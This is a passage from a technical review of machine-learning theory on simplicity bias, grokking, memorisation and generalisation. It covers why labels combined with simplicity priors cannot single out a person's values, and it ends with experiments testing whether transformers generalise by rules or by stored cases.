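These results come from networks with random weights, and training could in principle override them. But when Mingard and colleagues combined the prior from random weights with the fit to the training data, they could predict the main trends in what trained networks learned. They also found that the network with a strong bias toward simple functions most often learned a function simpler than the target. If that carries over to value labels, a learner trained on labels from a complicated rule will tend to learn a simpler rule that fits the training cases. However, the evidence comes mostly from very small networks, and "simple" here means that a function's outputs, written as a string, compress well, which need not match what a person would call a simple rule.

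### Delayed generalisation

Some networks first memorise their training data and generalise only long after reaching 100% training accuracy, which researchers call grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this with an argument much like the bit count above, but measures the size of the network's weights instead of bits. The networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit already handles new examples. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size. If the network also learns it more slowly, the network memorises first, and training then gradually moves weight from the memorising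 circuit to the general one.

The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible problems. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the general method did not. The theory also predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of the same data, which nobody had reported before. This happened in the experiments, where test accuracy fell sharply from near 100% to near zero below a threshold subset size. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, 83% in one example.

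Confirmed predictions of this kind are good evidence that efficiency is part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. The account also fits Song and Ye's finding that some networks generalise at once, since whichever solution is learned fastest appears first and lasts if it is also the most efficient.

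The sharp transition happens only if there is nothing in between the memorising circuit and the general one. A network trained on human judgements could combine many partial rules with some stored cases and might never show such a transition. Still, the reversal on small subsets suggests that long fine-tuning on a few labelled cases could replace a rule the model already had with a memory of those cases.

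### Prequential coding and in-context learning

It is hard to say how many bits a neural network's learned rule takes, because that depends on how precisely one records millions of weights. The prequential code avoids the problem. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the sender and the receiver start with identical networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, both sides train on that label, and they repeat this for the next. The receiver can rebuild every network along the way, so the sender never transmits any weights. The total length is

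L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(label i | network trained on labels 1 to i − 1)

Suppose two learners both learn a rule that has 5% exceptions, and each gives even odds on every label until it finds the rule. The first finds it after 60 labels, so it needs 60 + 940 × 0.286 = 329 bits to encode 1,000 labels. The second finds it after 500 labels and needs 643 bits. Using the rule from the start would have taken 286 bits. The excess, called the regret, is 43 bits for the first learner and 357 for the second, so a rule counts as complex if the learner needs many examples to find it. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights. On two standard image datasets, the regret and the error on new images had a correlation above 0.9.

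Training a language model minimises a version of this sum. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from those before it, and the loss adds up −log p over the sequence. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loss is exactly a prequential code length, with the earlier part of the prompt as the training data. To keep the total loss low, a model must fit the examples in its prompt and find the pattern after only a few of them. Training therefore penalises both error and complexity, even though the loss has no explicit term for complexity.

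The guarantee has limits. A complete description of the data has to include the learner as well, and a learner that had memorised one dataset could encode it briefly only because the learner's own description was very long. Elmoznino and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many tasks. The equivalence also concerns the training objective, which a trained model may not fully optimise. In experiments on synthetic tasks, including regression and the code-breaking game Mastermind, they found that current in-context learners can underfit and fail on new kinds of task.

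### Generalising first and memorising later

A model trained on a limited set of tasks can also lower its loss by memorising them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models memorise or generalise. In one of its settings, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of balls, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next draw from the previous ones. A memorising predictor infers which of the D training urns the draws came from and uses that urn's mix. A generalising predictor estimates the mix from the draws themselves, so it also works for a new urn. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns but has to store all D of them.

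They model the transformer as a weighted average of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in training loss. ΔK^β is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's predictions. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the model generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss can overtake it, and the model switches to memorising. For example, if α = 0.5, γΔL = 1 and the complexity term is 100, the switch comes at N = 10,000. Doubling the complexity term moves it to N = 40,000. Adding urns therefore delays memorising more than proportionally.

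The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, with only three fitted constants for 11 training runs. It explained 97% of the variance on average in the linear-regression setting. Wider networks memorised more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller.

It is less clear whether networks always end up memorising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from K random processes and found evidence of two thresholds for K. Below the lower one, the network memorised without ever reaching the best general solution. Between the two, it reached that solution and later lost it. Above the upper one, they think it generalises indefinitely because it can't encode so many processes. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, although their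 formula allows the switch to take arbitrarily long when the memorising and generalising predictors give nearly the same answers.

The number of training tasks may also be a stand-in for how far the set of tasks departs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) show that for linear regression, the general solution is approximately the memorising solution without its more complicated terms. A learner that picks up simple terms first will therefore generalise on the way to memorising, which makes generalisation a form of underfitting. The more complicated terms depend on the departure from a Gaussian. They trained transformers on 256 tasks, adjusted to remove the main departure, and these transformers kept generalising throughout training. Transformers trained on an ordinary set of 256 tasks went on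 to memorise.

Other recent experiments showed the same order of events. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rose over training when there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily when there were 100. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that a trained transformer's performance on new tasks had dropped from its peak, and that removing memorised information reversed about half of the drop.

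Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, measured the change in bits. Their artificial grammar has six categories of ten words each, and every sentence has six words. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.44 bits per sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular sentence needs 20.93. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for a training sentence, the difference must come from memorisation. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.93 for both training and held-out sentences. Later, in the larger models, it dropped below 20.93 for training sentences and rose for held-out ones. This contradicts the view of Morris and colleagues that models begin to generalise only once their capacity is full.

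None of these studies used human judgements, but each task can be compared to one person's standard. A model trained on examples from a few people could learn to recognise which person it was dealing with, and then treat a new person as whichever of them was most similar. Training on more people and for less time should both reduce that risk.

### The case for memorising

The two-part code records exceptions as noise, so they don't affect the verdict for a new case. But Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many kinds of data a learner has to memorise some labels, even ones that look like errors, to approach the best possible accuracy.

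Real data often contain a few common types of case and a long tail of rare ones. Most privacy questions put to an assistant might concern friends and colleagues, with an occasional one about a dead relative's medical records or a witness in a trial. In a dataset of n labelled cases, some rare types will appear exactly once, and the learner may be unable to work out their labels from the rest. Some of these types have a frequency of about 1/n and are likely to come up again, while others are so rare that they will almost never recur, and one example isn't enough to tell which is which. The best policy is to store the labels of all these single cases, because storing a useless label does little harm and failing to store a useful one causes errors.

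Feldman turns this into a lower bound on error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single cases the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a type, averaged over the prior distribution of frequencies,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

In his example there are 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15%. With yes/no labels, a learner that guessed on those examples would be right half the time, so the same calculation gives a gap of about 4 points.

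Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner gets the case right when it is in the training set but probably wouldn't if it were removed. Training methods that protect privacy prevent this, but they reduce accuracy. In one comparison he cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7% with such a method and 92.8% without. The examples that models trained this way get wrong tend to be atypical ones or outliers. In later work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised images from training sets and found that accuracy fell. They also found many cases where the correct answer on a test image depended on a single similar training image. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a study of language tasks also supports the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised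 rare examples can also help with new combinations of features.

How much of this applies to value labels depends on how noisy the labels are. Feldman multiplies the loss from not fitting a single case by the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If a yes/no label has a 70% chance of being right, that difference is 0.4, and the loss of 4 points shrinks to 1.6. For a common type of case, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and storing a mistaken label can make the learner less accurate. Memorising does harm when many labels are wrong, according to the survey.

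So the disagreement with the two-part code is about whether an exception helps predict other cases. If exceptions are scattered at random, a learner should ignore them when judging new cases. If each exception represents a small group of similar cases, the learner should apply the rule to common cases and generalise from stored examples to rare ones. Finding memorised labels in a model therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the rule.

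### Simple in which vocabulary?

The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest description of a dataset differs by at most a constant, which stops mattering when the dataset is large enough. But the constant can be larger than the full length of a short rule, and with a few hundred labels it may determine which hypothesis is selected.

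Suppose we encode rules about the three-feature replies by using 2 bits for the number of features a rule mentions, then more bits to identify those features and specify whether each must be present or absent. "Long is bad" mentions one feature and takes 4.6 bits. "Bad if and only if it shares a private fact without consent" mentions two and takes 5.6 bits, so the length shortcut starts out twice as probable. If the language has a single word for sharing a private fact without consent, both rules mention one feature and need the same number of bits.

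In a neural network, the weights and the training procedure serve as the description language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) argues that in transformers, the prior over the weights determines the description length, and therefore which kinds of solution the objective favours. A pretrained model has already learned many concepts from text, so it may need only a few bits to specify a rule about consent. If pretraining shortened the 60-bit rule to 20 bits, the rule would give a shorter description than the table from 29 labels onward, instead of from 85. However, pretraining also supplies concepts such as length, politeness and confidence, so shortcuts based on them take fewer bits too.

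## Why labels and simplicity together do not single out a person's values

A simplicity prior can help a learner choose between "long is bad" and the privacy rule. If the learner picks the wrong rule at first, another label can correct it, because the two rules predict different labels for some replies. But more labels cannot settle the choice between two accounts of a person that predict the same labels and differ only in which labels they count as mistakes.

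### Learning with no prior preference

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the classical no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns a learner with no reason to favour one hypothesis over another. Averaged over every possible rule, all learning methods make the same number of errors on cases outside the training set.

In the three-feature example, 16 complete labellings fit the four labelled replies. The short leak (1,0,0) is "bad" in eight of them and "acceptable" in the other eight, and the other three unlabelled replies split the same way. Whatever four verdicts a learner gives on the unlabelled replies, one labelling agrees with all four, four agree with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. The average is two out of four, the same as random guessing. The privacy rule and the length shortcut both have this average. They disagree on every unlabelled reply, so the labelling that fits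 all four verdicts of one fits none of the other's.

A fifth label cuts the 16 labellings to eight, but each reply still unlabelled is "bad" in four of those eight. So labels on some cases give no evidence about others unless the learner starts out favouring some hypotheses. In practice, learners always do. The essay *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* concedes that no-free-lunch theorems, like most arguments for radical scepticism, generally don't matter in practice, but argues that human preferences are an exception because simplicity priors don't help there.

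### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the full case for that exception. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy π says what the person does in each situation s.
- The reward R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it.
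- The planner p is the map from rewards to policies. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The learner has to find the right pair. To separate this problem from the difficulty of learning from limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person would do.

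Suppose a labeller cares only about privacy but skims short replies and misses what is in them. She labels the long leak (1,0,1) "bad" and the other seven kinds of reply "acceptable", including the short leak (1,0,0). Here the situations are replies and the actions are the two labels. At least five accounts of her fit all eight labels.

| What she values | How she gets from there to her labels | Label her values favour for the short leak | Label her values favour for the long leak |
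|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Judges correctly, but misses leaks in short replies | bad | bad |
| Giving exactly the labels she gives | Maximises perfectly | acceptable | bad |
| Nothing | Gives these labels whatever she values | no preference | no preference |
| Giving the opposite of every label she gives | Minimises perfectly | bad | acceptable |
| The reverse of privacy | Reverses her values, then judges as in the top row | acceptable | acceptable |

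Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate. The perfect maximiser has the reward R_π, which is 1 for whatever action the policy π takes and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The account on which she values nothing has a reward of zero and an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward is. The perfect minimiser has the reward −R_π and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward.

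Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This is true because p can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that the possible loss is large by applying a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. The bound says that whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) thought that this part of the paper added little to the earlier result, and that the new contribution was the part on simplicity.

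### What the simplicity argument proves

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is. A short instruction applies its planner to its reward, which gives π. Another short instruction wraps π in a planner that ignores its input, and a third attaches a reward of zero. The result is the indifferent pair, so

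K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions. The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs, because building R_π from π takes only a check of whether an action is the one the policy takes, and a greedy planner is only a search for the largest number. A companion result covers the bottom row of the table. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward changes the complexity by at most c bits, so every sensible account of a person has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite values.

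These results are proven for any programming language that can express the few operations involved in at most c bits. Some such condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that any reasonable language meets the c-bit condition.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Penalising only complex rewards or only complex planners fails too, because each degenerate pair has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

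The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is far from it, and they defend this informally. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also determines how bad each mistake is in every situation, whereas for a degenerate pair this never varies. Judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can shift with the order of the questions, which suggests that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. Nobody has yet found a simple way to derive a sensible pair from behaviour.

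### Why more observations do not help

One new label can help a learner choose between scoring functions that predict different choices, such as the privacy score and the length score. But the five accounts of the skimming labeller predict the same label in every case, so every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them the same as in the prior. In Lavaland, a designer's reward for a map with lava would have supplied the missing information, but no extra case would help the learner choose among these five accounts.

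*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the paper, compares this with physics, where no experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to distinguish them, because both theories give the right predictions. The choice between sets of preferences does matter, because an AI that maximises one set may act very differently from an AI that maximises another, even if both sets predict the same human behaviour.

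Some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards is harmless, such as the choice of zero point and scale. Other ambiguities disappear when the learner sees the person in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers have dealt with these ambiguities, and count the unknowns. With S situations and A actions, a person's choice probabilities contain S(A − 1) independent numbers. The discount factor (the weight on future rewards), the rewards and the beliefs about consequences contain 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A. For ten situations and two actions, that makes 211 unknowns and only 10 observed quantities.

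Even if the discount factor and the beliefs are known, a trivial formula fits any behaviour perfectly:

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The trivial formula rewards each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it, much as R_π does for a person who never varies. Suppose a commuter buys a bus ticket every morning. The ticket costs money, and the benefit comes later, with the ride. The formula assigns the reward to the purchase itself, so it predicts that the commuter will keep buying tickets after the bus route closes.

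Watching the commuter after the closure would expose the error. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify a reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the learner already knows the planner, the process by which people turn rewards into choices. A learner that also has to infer the planner could explain the continued purchases as a habit the commuter would rather not have or as a fondness for tickets, and a third environment would not show which explanation is right.

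### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest description of a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is very complex too. If people do act by applying flawed planning to fairly stable desires, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may contain the desires and the flaws as separate parts. The degenerate pairs would then have to be built from that program and would be slightly longer. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 20 bits shorter starts out about a million times as probable, so degenerate pairs can be within a constant of the minimum length and still be much less likely than the sensible one.

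The NeurIPS reviewer noted that the constant in the submitted version could be large, which would make the result much weaker, and asked for an upper bound. The reviewer also thought the assumption about the complexity of the sensible pair was poorly justified, but expected the central claim to hold and raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions. One could instead start from an empty universe and add a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Specifying this list takes only a few more bits than specifying the simplest real theory, because the list can be generated from that theory.

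The comparison with angels answers part of this objection, since prediction is most of what people want from a physical theory. But physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and a bare list of events doesn't show that. The more serious doubt is about the premise that the shortest program for a human being has one part that holds the desires and another that holds the flaws. The program may have many parts, and someone would then have to decide, on grounds other than simplicity, which of them the AI should respect and which it should correct.

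Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that a simplicity prior is not guaranteed to find a person's values, but not that it must fail. For neural networks trained on labels, however, success would require something beyond the bias toward simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured. That bias concerns a network's outputs, and all five accounts of the skimming labeller have identical outputs, so it does not favour a network that keeps her values and her lapses separate. A network might still keep them separate if that happened to be the easiest way to compute the labels, but we could not tell from its predictions.

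### Learning a person's errors from data

Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete look-up table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets an AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI also needs a model of mistakes that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, and accuracy doesn't show how to build one. Christiano accepts that simple models of mistakes work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

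An obvious response is to learn the mistakes from data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using grid worlds with seven rewarded squares. They trained a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a reward and produced the demonstrator's actions. Some of the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping off course.

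Shah and colleagues point out that it is not enough to assume the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps, because a perfect minimiser of the reversed reward does that too. So they added a further assumption. In one version, they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. In another, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the rest. They also ran the joint training without first training the planner to imitate an optimal agent.

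| Method | Share of the possible reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward, average over 12 demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly on new maps, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, started as optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network planner that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
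| Network planner that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 61.3% |

On held-out maps with the same rewards but walls in different places, the planner with no such start predicted actions best for all 12 demonstrators, yet it recovered almost nothing of what they wanted. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues used an exact planning algorithm instead of a network, it predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, but recovered 98.1% of the reward. Choosing between these methods by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that learned the least about values.

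The two successful versions didn't get their extra assumption from the data. Starting from an optimal planner worked because most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal. The benefit of learning the biases was smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network.

A person's errors can be informative if the learner has the right model of them. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a driver approaching a merge. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, so the manoeuvre carries no information about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake first. In the paper's simulations, most kinds of irrationality could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did, if the learner modelled them correctly. A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour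 and kept its prior. The researchers used simulations partly because nobody can check the answer against independent knowledge of a real person's reward function.

Cruder models of human error can still improve reward learning. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which combined simulations with a user study, found that fitting a single rationality coefficient to human data for each type of feedback helped even when people had systematic biases, while overestimating how rational people are seriously harmed learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors also simplifies by treating the person's policy as fixed over time, although people may still be learning.

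### Assumptions from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Someone who sees a man run for a train and miss it concludes that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which desires are likely and what counts as approximately rational. An AI would need some of them built in, and the hope is that a few would be enough for it to learn people's values from data.

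The assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal is one example. Knowing the reward in some cases is another, and it has worked outside simulations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. With that reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players believed serve direction affects their chances.

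Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining the agent's internal reasoning. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could read her reasoning as a program would see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, which is hard to establish for a brain.

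Experiments on the person offer another route, and Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out its limits precisely in *From Observation to Intervention*. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and an AI sees only the choices. Suppose the user perceives 90% of successes as successes, but also 30% of failures. Options with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 then look like options with rates of 0.78 and 0.60. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. No method based on choices alone can tell the two users apart better than guessing, however many choices it uses.

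They then let the AI make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias explains away the failures of an option they already trust and sticks with it. If the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures lets the AI tell the two apart with as low an error rate as desired. The test can be useless for detecting a fixed misperception, because a user who misses some successes but recognises every failure reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. The test also assumes that the AI already has models of the two kinds of user it is comparing. Without them, it could conclude that someone who stays with a failing option values it for reasons other than success.

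### Separating values from errors in instance labels

Preference comparisons have the same ambiguity as behaviour in general. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B as

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better A would seem on careful reflection, β is how much attention the labeller gives to that difference, and η is a default, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. Suppose labellers choose A 88% of the time, which makes the log-odds 2. A may be better by 2, with full attention (β = 1) and no default. It may be better by 10, with an attention of 0.2. Or B may be better by 3, with full attention and a default of 5 in favour of A.

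The paper proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of rewards can fit any set of comparison probabilities. So more labels of the same kind, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards can't by themselves recover the labellers' considered preferences. If the defaults are all zero, the majority choice shows which of two answers is better, but not by how much. An even split may then mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way labellers rarely notice.

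A good fit to the Bradley–Terry formula does not rule out error either. If labellers consistently prefer familiar formats, answers in those formats get a bonus in every comparison, and the formula includes the bonus in their scores without fitting any worse. Standard reward modelling makes the normative assumption that inconsistent choices are mistakes and consistent ones express values. This works for random slips, which average out, but not for the skimming labeller, whose mistake is consistent.

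Her labels do follow a compact rule, "bad if and only if the reply is long and shares a private fact without consent", but the condition about length comes from her skimming, not her values. A simplicity prior might at first lead a learner to the plain privacy rule, with the short leaks stored as exceptions. If 5% of the labelled replies are short leaks, recording those exceptions takes 0.286 bits per label. If the length condition takes 10 bits to state, adding it shortens the whole description after about 35 labels. From then on, the learner that compresses the labels best includes her mistake in its rule. That rule predicts all her labels, including held-out ones, but an assistant that follows it will share private facts without consent in short replies.

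Collecting more of her labels would only make the learner more confident, whereas getting her to read the short replies properly would change the labels. In the attention model, when attention (β) is low, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows roughly as 1/β², so halving attention roughly quadruples the number. If labellers pay no attention to the relevant difference, no number of labels is enough.

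## Whether transformers generalise by rules or by stored cases

A set of labels may fit several rules, and a learner may reproduce the labels without using a rule at all. To tell whether it uses one, researchers look for cases where a rule and a comparison with stored cases give different answers. Psychologists first ran such experiments on people. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reviews them and finds that neither kind of theory explains all the data, since people use rules for items that are easy to confuse and stored cases for items that are distinct.

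### Withholding one combination of features

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this kind of experiment into a test for machine learning. In their example, an object is a "dax" if it is green and a "fep" if it is purple, whatever its shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle, a combination it has never seen.

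| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Similarity-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond: dax; purple circle: fep | Dax by colour, fep by shape | Tie |
| Zero shot | Green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep; purple circle: fep | Dax | Tie |

Under partial exposure, the two kinds of learner generalise differently. One diamond is a dax and the other is a fep, so shape can't determine the name, and colour is the only single feature that fits. A learner that goes by similarity gains nothing from the purple diamond, which has no feature in common with a green circle. The green circle still matches one example in colour and another in shape, and those two examples have different names.

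Subtracting accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy under zero shot measures case-based generalisation. A learner that names the green circle correctly 95% of the time under zero shot and 50% under partial exposure scores 0.45, and a pure rule learner scores 0. Without the subtraction, a failure to learn about colour could be mistaken for reliance on similarity. The cue-conflict condition separately shows whether the learner favours one feature from the start.

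The same design works for value labels. Suppose labellers mark a short reply "bad" because it leaks a private fact without consent, and mark harmless replies, both short and long, "acceptable". A learner that has picked up the privacy rule will call a long leak bad. A learner that goes by similarity will find the long leak equally close to the short leak and to a long harmless reply. Unlike the four labelled replies used earlier, these labels rule out length as the explanation, so a wrong verdict on the long leak can't be due to ambiguous data.

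On simple two-dimensional data, Dasgupta and colleagues found that a linear model scored zero for case-based generalisation, while a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training data, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and larger ones were more case-based. Standard networks for text and images were case-based too. The researchers also show that the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the labels doesn't determine how a learner will extrapolate. So a developer who knows how strongly length correlates with approval can't predict the verdict on a long leak without knowing which combinations of features the training set contained.

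### Labels in the weights and labels in the prompt

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers, supplying the labelled cases either as training data or in the prompt. Each item consisted of two vectors, one for each feature. Transformers trained on the three combinations classified the withheld one entirely by the rule.

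To test learning from the prompt, the researchers first trained transformers to use examples in context, with new classes and labels in every sequence. They then gave the transformers the three combinations as examples. The transformers chose the two competing labels equally often, as expected if they judged by similarity. The prompt also contained a third label, so random guessing would have produced a different pattern.

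A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, showed evidence of partly rule-based generalisation. The researchers gave nonsense names to objects described with colour and shape words. The model favoured colour even when the examples gave it no reason to, so the researchers measured how far its answers moved from that baseline. The answers moved toward whichever feature the examples supported. A model with 7 billion parameters showed less of this effect, and one with 1 billion showed essentially none.

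Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since adding layers and attention heads didn't make the small transformers follow rules in context. Training them on sequences where only the rule gave the right answer did. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models get similar training from natural language, which constantly combines familiar parts in new ways.

Fine-tuning a model on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt does not ensure that it learns a rule. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tested also stored what they learned in their weights, and they were largely case-based. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught artificial grammars to 18 open models, using the same example strings for fine-tuning and for prompts, and checked whether the models gave grammatical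 strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on new strings from the training grammar. On strings from other grammars, the two methods did equally well, and both generalised only to grammars close to the original.

### Arithmetic with a region left out

Addition has an exact rule and no noise in its labels, so it should favour rule learning. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99, a set of about 10,000 problems. When they trained it on a random 70% of these problems, it solved all the others. They then withheld only the 441 problems in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. Although the model now trained on more than 95% of the problems, it failed in the middle of the withheld block and succeeded only near the edges, where it had seen similar sums.

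Similar holes appeared in modular addition, addition in base 9, a linear formula and word problems about chickens and rabbits. They also appeared elsewhere in the grid, with larger ranges of numbers, and in the bigger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. When the researchers shrank the block to a side of 10, the hole disappeared, because every withheld problem then had a close neighbour in the training set. The random split did not reveal these holes, and GPT-2's held-out accuracy under that split suggested that it had learned to add.

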